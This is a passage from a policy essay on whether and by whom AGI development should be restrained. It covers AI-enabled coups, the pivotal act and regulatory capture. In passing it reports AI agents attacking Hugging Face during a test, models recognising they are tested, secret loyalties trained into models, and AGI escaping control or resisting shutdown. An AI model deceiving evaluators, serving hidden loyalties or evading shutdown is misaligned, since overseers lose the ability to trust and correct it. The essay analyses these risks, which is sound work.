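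Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see when training begins. METR's staff inside the company could probably confirm the actual start date, but they can't know what Anthropic would have done otherwise. The post also notes that Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, but exempts alignment, security and safety work. Safety researchers therefore get a two-week head start with each frontier model. This is a small version of the extra time Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want, though Anthropic decides which projects count as safety work.

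All of this assumes that AGI could be dangerous enough for it to matter how researchers spend their time. Some people reject restraint because they think the danger is silly. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* suggests asking them what they would say if they changed their minds about the danger. Some might then support restraint, which would mean that they disagree about the risk, not about how researchers should spend their time.

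### Does talk of AGI hide present harms?

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the best-known version of this complaint in a 2024 paper. They group seven movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, under the name TESCREAL. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, gives their thesis that the push for AGI has its roots in twentieth-century eugenics and that its supporters use the language of safety to evade accountability.

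Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises Gebru and Torres's case. They argue that a company can call itself a safety organisation while it sells unsafe products, mistreats workers and gathers power. Its systems have no defined purpose, so nobody can design a proper test of what they should and shouldn't do. The race to build them also takes resources and attention from more useful research. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems with well-defined tasks.

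This is as much an argument against building AGI as against worrying about it. Somebody who wants a treaty to stop AGI could accept their recommendation in full. Their complaint applies most strongly to people who build AGI in order to steer it. Even if they are right about where the movement's ideas came from, we can't infer from that what people neglect today because of those ideas.

In a 2023 editorial, the journal *Nature* made a narrower claim about attention that is easier to test. It urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public discusses risk).

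*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. A control group saw no headlines, while the other participants saw five, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

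The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed these ratings. The adjusted *P* value is the probability of a result at least that strong if the headlines had no effect, corrected for testing many hypotheses. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
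| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only the drop of 0.42 points supports the idea of distraction. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and didn't reappear in the larger third experiment. People in every group also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, concludes that the claim about distraction "simply is not true".

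That goes too far, because Hoes and Gilardi measured only what members of the public thought after reading a few headlines. A person can worry more about two risks at once, but money or parliamentary time spent on one can't also be spent on the other. The experiments also can't show what years of such headlines do, or how editors and ministers choose their subjects. The European Union's AI Act covers both discrimination in hiring and the systemic risks of large models, so a legislature can deal with both. But nobody knows what the Act would have contained if fewer people had talked about extinction.

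Loi and colleagues argue from money and access instead. They note that an Open Philanthropy programme placed a fellow with the American senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and that Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This is decent evidence of influence, but it doesn't show that any measure against present harms failed as a result. They accept that work on present and future risks could help each other in theory, but think this fails when people multiply a small chance of extinction by an almost infinite number of future lives, since no present harm can outweigh the result. That is a fair objection to the calculation, but it doesn't apply to somebody who puts the chance of catastrophe within a decade at 10%, as Evan Hubinger of Anthropic does, because the people alive today are then reason enough to act.

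Warnings about extinction may attract too little attention to distract people from much else. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy organisations, find that such warnings haven't produced lasting public engagement. People avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and don't see how the warnings relate to them. Concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. A campaign to steer AGI might therefore do better by talking about present harms.

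### Do limits on who builds AI weaken resilience?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread through society gradually, like electricity. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they oppose "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit how many actors can get powerful AI, such as licences for developers, export controls and bans on open-weight models. They want governments to focus on resilience, society's capacity to absorb harm and recover. They argue that nonproliferation "directs attention away from more robust defenses" at the places attackers would target.

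For biological weapons, such defences include screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. For hacking, they include paying people to report software flaws and helping hospitals and power companies find their own. These measures work even if someone steals a model or trains one in secret. Limits on who can build AI may also make society more fragile. If everyone depends on a few models, one flaw affects them all, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

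Narayanan and Kapoor divide resilience policies into four groups, and only one of them conflicts with restraint:

- Protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets, would be worthwhile whatever happens with AI.
- Research on risks, transparency from developers, technical expertise in government and international cooperation would make a limit on AGI easier to design and enforce.
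- Early warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers would help to show when developers should stop.
- Open-weight releases, more competition and several competing regulators would spread power more widely, but they might make a superintelligence harder to control.

They recommend pursuing the last group cautiously and being ready to change course. That works for competition between regulators, which a government can end. It doesn't work for an open-weight release, where resilience and restraint conflict because nobody can take the weights back.

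Limiting AI and building resilience also compete for officials' time. Proposed limits may give governments an excuse to neglect resilience, but they would probably neglect it anyway. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan explain why governments have done so little about resilience. It requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and decades of added procedure have left the American government bad at all three. Restrictions on AI companies look attractive because the president can impose them alone.

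Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that rivals can match frontier models within months. If restrictions delay rivals by only a few months, governments should focus on preparing for everyone to have the same abilities. But a few months can help defenders. In Epoch AI's test, GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, so delaying the release of such a model would give users time to update. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run. Their estimate also concerns abilities that somebody has already built. A treaty that kept everyone from training a model might delay its abilities by years, if states could agree on one.

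Their deeper disagreement with people who fear AGI is about whether resilience would be enough. They call catastrophic misalignment speculative, arguing that a system that took its orders too literally would fail at minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. The July attack on Hugging Face partly supports them, since the damage was small and OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards. But the agents attacked a real company during a test, before anyone had decided to trust them with anything. Better defences might have stopped them, but nobody can safely test whether any defence would stop a system far more capable than the defenders.

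### When steering is a distraction

The complaint that steering takes people away from technical research matters most to a safety-minded person choosing a job. Suppose 100 people work on steering, and success would cut the chance of catastrophe by three percentage points. Suppose also that the same people would cut it by half a point if they could all do technical research instead and developers used everything they found. Steering is then a distraction if its chance of success is below 0.5 / 3, or about 17%. The threshold falls if some of them would be poor researchers, or if developers wouldn't use the results without pressure.

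| Share who could do the research well | Chance that developers use it without pressure | Chance of success that steering needs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 17% |
| 100% | 50% | 8% |
| 30% | 100% | 5% |
| 30% | 50% | 2.5% |

These numbers are also invented, but they show which facts would support the complaint. Steering is most likely to be a distraction when it has little chance of success, good researchers are scarce and could do either job, and developers would use the researchers' work even if no one restrained them. If other people would have filled the research posts anyway, the half point and the threshold both shrink.

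A researcher with a promising way to make models safer and cheaper to run should probably keep working on it, since companies will want it. The choice is less clear for someone who designs tests for dangerous abilities, because those tests help only if a company is willing to act on the results. A chip engineer who has no ideas about alignment, but can build a method rival states would trust for verifying where chips are, takes almost nothing from alignment research by working on a treaty.

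## Would control by a group of researchers be desirable?

Steering AGI could be a mistake even if it took nothing away from safety research, because it could put the wrong people in charge. Suppose the practical obstacles disappeared, and a few hundred safety-minded researchers could decide whether anyone builds AGI, who builds it, how, and how fast. They would understand the technology better than any parliament does, but they would be deciding for about eight billion people who had never chosen them.

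### Why researchers might decide well

Some of the decisions need expert knowledge. When a model behaves well in a test, somebody has to judge whether it is safe or has recognised that it is being tested, and few officials could do that. In his second essay on pacing, Amodei thinks the danger of building AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the comparison to rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, the people who make these decisions need to understand them and take the danger seriously.

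Researchers can also act faster than legislators. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to greet another tree. For example, the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, legislators were still negotiating it when GPT-4 came out, and the Commission could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026.

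The best argument for control by researchers is that if careful people give up their influence, the choice passes to whoever carries on, not to humanity as a whole. Because of the unilateralist's curse, that person is likely to be an optimist. Control by researchers should therefore be compared with control by today's executives and investors, whom the public didn't choose either. This is a good reason to want somebody to restrain the least careful developer, but a government could do that instead.

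### The pivotal act

Yudkowsky took this reasoning furthest in 2022. He argued that AI chips are everywhere and methods keep improving, so about two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. In his view, if the leader holds back, that only delays the disaster. A careful group would therefore have to carry out what he calls a "pivotal act", using its AGI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one.

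Yudkowsky's usual example of an act that would stop rivals is to "burn all GPUs", that is, destroy the world's AI chips. He doesn't recommend it, but uses it as a slight overestimate of how powerful the AGI would have to be. He says the acts he knows of are too extreme for polite discussion. He also thinks nothing milder would work, because a system too weak to be dangerous is too weak to stop a rival six months behind. The group would therefore have to make a very powerful system safe at the first serious attempt. Yudkowsky would accept a system that could perform such an act with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, because he thinks the alternative is worse.

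A small model shows how much depends on that last judgement. Let *R* be the chance of catastrophe if nobody plans a pivotal act. A group that does plan one has a chance *q* of building AGI first. Its act then ends the danger with probability *p* and causes a catastrophe otherwise. If someone else gets there first, the risk is *R* plus an amount *a*, because rivals who fear the plan will hurry. The total risk is

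*q* × (1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*) × (*R* + *a*)

This is lower than *R* only if *R* is greater than (1 − *p*) + *a* × (1 − *q*) / *q*. The table gives that threshold for a group with a 20% chance of being first. The numbers are invented.

| Chance that the act works | Rivals don't react | Rivals' fear adds 5 points | Rivals' fear adds 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| 90% | 10% | 30% | 50% |

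So planning a pivotal act can make sense to someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain, but it looks reckless to almost everyone else. Evan Hubinger puts the chance of disaster at more than 10%, which most people would consider high. A 15% chance, for example, would justify the plan only if the act were very likely to work and rivals hardly reacted. In the model, every outcome short of catastrophe also counts as a success, including one in which the group ends up ruling the world.

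Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, thinks the main problem is how rivals would react. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he agrees that no weak act would be enough, and concludes that no single group should plan a strong one. If a laboratory intends to destroy everyone's chips, other laboratories will fear that it will destroy the world by mistake, so they will try to carry out their own pivotal acts first. The laboratory would also have to employ people who are willing to violate property rights and national borders. Its chief executive might reasonably wonder whether one of them would steal the AGI and use it for his own idea of the greater good.

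Critch proposes a "pivotal process" instead, in which many companies and states each carry out part of the change. In his example, the internet becomes much more secure, and a network of devices in many countries uses electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that this sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. Another commenter wondered how the system would tell a rogue AI from a human hacker, and what a false alarm about equipment in China or Russia would cause.

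Yudkowsky is right that sharing the work among many institutions doesn't make the result any less coercive, but it does change how they achieve it. Each part needs somebody's agreement, so people can object before the whole system is in place, and no laboratory has to prepare in secret to overpower the others. The 2025 draft treaty from MIRI, Yudkowsky's own institute, includes inspections and chip registers, which are a pivotal process with many of the details filled in. This proposal is closer to Critch's idea than to a pivotal act.

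### Who gave them the right?

Researchers can estimate how likely a model is to escape its developer's control, but they can't determine from their expertise in AI how much of that risk other people should bear, or for what benefit. If AGI could prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths in the world each year, delaying it by one year would lead to six million deaths that it could have prevented. If the delay reduced the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points, it would save an expected eight million of the eight billion people alive today. The two figures are close, and a person dying of cancer may weigh them differently from a healthy twenty-year-old without either of them making a technical mistake.

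The scientists who advised on the use of the atomic bomb in 1945 claimed no special competence in political problems, for much the same reason. Aguirre applies the point to AGI, observing that each company and country in the race believes it would be the best steward of the power AGI brings. He argues that humanity as a whole, acting through governments, should make a decision this large and irreversible, rather than a few chief executives making it by default.

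Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, makes a similar objection to Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere and finds parts of his plan appealing, but doesn't want him to set the pace, because good intentions easily give way to commercial pressure and Anthropic can revise any voluntary promise that gets in its way. Karpf would have the same objection to a wiser and kinder chief executive, since the public couldn't remove that person either.

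Nobody could get the consent of every person alive, and democracies don't require it for other dangerous technologies. Instead, people usually elect representatives who can change the rules. The AI employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* seem to accept this. They signed a statement, which Clark reproduces, that "industry, government, and society at large" may need the option to slow down. Legislators might not choose what the researchers would. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), while Amodei opposes even a pause.

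### Do researchers want what the public wants?

Control by researchers would trouble fewer people if researchers wanted roughly what everyone else wants. The Pew Research Center compared AI experts with the public in a report published in April 2025. It surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts in the United States between August and October of that year. It found the experts through lists of authors and speakers at AI conferences.

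| Opinion | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
| More concerned than excited | 51% | 15% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 24% | 76% |
| Little or no confidence that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |
| More worried that government will regulate too little than too much | 58% | 56% |

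The experts expect far more good from AI than the public does, perhaps because they know more about it or because they earn their living from it. Yet the two groups agree closely about companies and regulation. Pew surveyed another 5,023 adults in June 2025 and found that the public's mood hadn't improved. Half were more concerned than excited, and one in ten was more excited than concerned.

Researchers also disagree with each other. In Pew's survey, 63% of male experts but only 36% of female experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. In late 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues asked 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals which speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% wanted it slower, 27% preferred the current speed, and 38% wanted it faster. No option had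 a majority, and a compromise between slower and faster would have left the speed unchanged. Some of them have probably changed their minds since, as Amodei did.

"Control by researchers" would in practice mean control by some researchers, and whoever picked the members would largely decide the policy. A safety-minded group could argue that the public agrees with it. In a 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre helped found, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% supported fast development with little regulation. The institute campaigns for restrictions, but Pew's results are broadly consistent with its poll.

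But a poll doesn't give researchers the authority to control AGI. People who tell an interviewer that they want AI to be safe haven't said how many extra years they would wait for a cure in exchange for that safety, or whom they would trust to decide. Most of the people affected also aren't American. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. A group that answered only to the US government would begin without the trust of most people elsewhere.

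### How a few people could stop needing everyone else

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. In August 1991 an elite Soviet unit would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that very capable AI could remove this protection in several ways:

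- A leader could replace soldiers, officials or staff with AI systems that obey him personally and ignore the law.
- Someone inside a developer could train a secret loyalty into a model. If that model helped to build later ones, it could pass the loyalty on, and armies and ministries might then buy systems that secretly served someone else.
- A small group could keep the best models for itself. It would then be far better than its opponents at planning, hacking, persuasion and designing weapons.

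If each person in a plot independently has a 1% chance of exposing it, a plot that needs 1,000 people has a 0.004% chance of staying secret (0.99^1000). With 100 people the chance is 37%, and with ten it is 90%. Real conspirators influence one another, so the true figures would differ, but replacing most of the people with machines would make a plot much easier to hide.

AI researchers are better placed than almost anyone to take control of AGI, because they train the systems. Solving alignment wouldn't prevent this, since a perfectly obedient AGI would obey whoever commanded it. In 2017 two of OpenAI's founders were already worried that Musk might gain absolute control over an AGI. A pivotal act would also require much the same abilities as a coup, because the group would need a system that could override every government that tried to stop it. Members who meant to give up that power afterwards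 might disagree about when it was safe to do so, and nobody outside the group could force them to give it up.

Davidson and his colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, and for outside experts to check models for hidden loyalties. They also want several institutions to share access to the most powerful abilities, so that none of them gets far ahead. These measures would be hard to reconcile with a plan that relies on one careful group having abilities that nobody else has.

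### The charge of regulatory capture

A group can also misuse its influence without seizing power, by writing rules that suit itself. Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules or officials that are supposed to restrain it. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Freedom Bunker, *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*, 2026). In August 2026 he attacked a proposal for a body that would test models before release. He compared it to queueing at the Department of Motor Vehicles and predicted that China would win while American models waited in line.

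Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) explains how the rules could protect the leaders. An audit costs about the same whatever the size of the company, so it is a much smaller burden for a big one. A $20 million audit, for example, would use up 40% of the budget of a start-up that spends $50 million a year, but only about 0.05% of Anthropic's annual spending on computing, at the company's rate in the third quarter of 2026. The article's historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier. Mark Zuckerberg admitted in 2018 that rules tend to favour big companies like his, which have the resources to comply, according to Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026).

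Critics also doubt that the people who would check Anthropic are independent of it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says METR gets part of its money from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. METR takes no payment from Anthropic for its work, but in a field this small, evaluators, funders and developers are often friends or former colleagues.

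When Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown in September, Sacks told them to "go ahead", in a reply that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces. He said that the two companies had a duopoly at the frontier and needed nobody's permission to slow down. Either company can indeed slow down alone, as Anthropic later did. But Sacks also told them that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree with each other not to build it. Such an agreement might require the antitrust exemption that he told them to stop asking for.

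Amodei has several replies. He wants lighter rules for small companies that aren't at the frontier, according to Lawfare. He has also listed decisions that cost Anthropic money, including delaying its Mythos model, refusing to sell to Chinese companies and clashing with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that these were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced the company to make some of them. The Townhall article criticized Amodei's first essay for omitting product liability, which would cost Anthropic more than audits. According to UA.News, he said in his second essay that companies that follow the rules should still be liable for damage, and that states should be free to set stricter rules.

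UA.News also quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok, who thinks that real capture happens slowly and mostly behind closed doors, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in public and are wary of the industry. That defence weakened in October, when someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Mowshowitz thought the draft was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation, objected that the draft would also make it very hard for the government to block a dangerous system. An Anthropic lobbyist promised to revise it.

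A rule can protect the company that proposed it even if the company meant well. Whether it does largely depends on whom the rule covers. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #179 Part 2* that the FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in the summer of 2026, would apply its full licensing scheme only to companies with very large revenue and AI spending. Start-ups would escape the worst of the cost. A fixed limit on training compute would burden them more over time, because as training budgets rise, more companies far behind the leaders will reach it. A limit that rises with the frontier would avoid this, but it would miss any danger that begins at a fixed level of ability.

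Even a well-designed rule can help the leading company stay ahead. If every frontier developer has to wait 90 days before using a new model in research, for example, rivals are less likely to overtake the leader. The public might accept that in exchange for more safety, but someone other than the leading company should judge whether the trade is worthwhile.

### One project or several?

The number of projects also affects how much power any group of researchers would have. In 2024, Hadshar, Davidson and MacAskill tentatively concluded that Western countries shouldn't merge their AGI work into a single project, mainly because doing so would concentrate power. When there are several developers, each has rivals that can match its abilities, hire its unhappy staff and expose what it does. A merged project would have no domestic rivals to check it in these ways, and the government supervising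 it might be the institution most tempted to use it.

They found the other effects harder to judge. Merging the Western companies' projects would end the race between them, but it could alarm China and make the international race worse. Merging could also either improve or weaken security. A single project would have fewer points of entry to guard and could get more help from intelligence agencies, but it would be a more attractive target for spies.

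This complicates the advice from the race models. Armstrong and colleagues recommended merging teams, but in their model a working AI counts as a success even if a tyrant controls it. Having few projects therefore makes sense if the main fear is an accident, but having several is better if the main fear is a dictatorship.

Others want to spread power much further. Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan (2022), in *Is Decentralized AI Safer?*, worry that if a handful of companies build AGI, it will reflect a narrow set of moral views. They propose governing AI projects through decentralised autonomous organisations, whose members vote on decisions using a blockchain, a public ledger that is very hard to alter. They work for Algovera, which funds AI projects in this way, so they have a stake in the idea.

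Their best example is a petition that about 4,000 Google employees signed in 2018 against using the company's technology in autonomous warfare. Google gave up a military contract, but Clifton and colleagues pointed out that the employees had no real vote, so management could reverse its decision at any time, as it did in 2025 when it dropped its pledge on AI weapons.

Clifton and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks. If an organisation discovered a technique that might lead to AGI, it would have to tell its voters so they could decide what to do, and any of them could leak it. One person can cast many votes by controlling many anonymous accounts. Large groups often fail to agree even when a solution exists, as with climate change. The voters would not necessarily be more representative than a company's staff. In an informal survey of 422 participants in such organisations, 79% were men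 aged between 20 and 40. An AGI that ran on a blockchain and earned its own money might also be very hard to shut down.

Publishing a model's weights spreads power furthest, because nobody can later take the model away from its users, but that also means nobody can stop them from misusing it. Mowshowitz argues that a law can't both let anyone publish any model and guard against catastrophic risks, so legislators have to choose. He considers powerful open-weight models unsafe. Somebody who worries more about tyranny than about terrorism could accept his reasoning and still choose to allow publication.

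| Arrangement | Risks it reduces | Risks it raises |
|---|---|---|
| One project | Racing between companies at home; one rash developer going ahead alone | Seizure of power; a more hostile race between states; mistakes that no rival is there to notice |
| Several companies | Seizure of power by any one of them | Racing; one rash developer going ahead alone |
| Open or decentralised development | Dependence on a few companies; a narrow set of values | Leaks and misuse; no way to recall a dangerous model |

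Restrictions can change how concentrated power is, sometimes in unexpected ways. A pause that binds all the leading companies equally spreads power, because others can catch up. If it binds only half of them, the other half pull ahead.

### When is expert influence defensible?

Societies already let experts make some decisions without letting them rule. Congress told the Federal Reserve to aim for stable prices and high employment, and the bank's officials set interest rates to meet those goals. They serve fixed terms and have to explain their decisions to Congress. A body of AI researchers could work similarly, under four conditions.

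The first is a public mandate. Elected legislators would decide how much risk is acceptable and which benefits are worth waiting for, and the researchers would work out which tests and limits follow from that. The organisers of Asilomar kept such questions off the agenda, which left the public's part of the decision unmade. If voters chose to go faster than the researchers wanted, the researchers could publish their objections, resign or refuse to do the work, but they couldn't overrule the voters. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 90% may find this impossible to accept, because for them legitimacy and survival conflict.

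The researchers would also need oversight from outsiders they neither pay nor choose. Karpf notes that banks have resident supervisors because the law requires them and backs them with heavy fines. He has seen entry-level jobs at Anthropic advertised at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who works in the same office, does similar work and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for one of those jobs. If Anthropic's own backers pay the evaluator a matching salary, the evaluator isn't independent.

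The overseers need checks of their own. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but ignored the question of aligning the officials who would hold the off-switch. Reason reports that the Pentagon has already labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after disputes over its defence contracts, so defence contractors could no longer use its products. Whether or not that decision was justified, an agency that can stop a training run could threaten to do so to win an unrelated dispute. Courts should be able to review the agency's decisions, and it should apply the same published tests to every developer.

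The researchers' powers should also be narrow. A body that can delay a training run until the model passes a test has a great deal of influence, but it can't use AGI to take over a country if it has no AGI. So the people who can stop AGI development shouldn't also control an AGI. This rules out the pivotal act, and it is an argument against letting a leading developer set the pace for the others. A narrow body can still make serious mistakes, but if it wrongly stops a model, someone can allow the model later.

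Finally, somebody must be able to remove the researchers in practice, not just have the formal authority to do so. OpenAI's board had that authority when it dismissed Altman in 2023, but it couldn't make the dismissal last because the staff took his side. A group that commands a highly capable AI might be even harder to remove, since it wouldn't need the staff's support. Whoever has the power to dismiss such a group should therefore control something the group needs, such as the data centres that run its models, before those models become powerful enough to make dismissal impossible.
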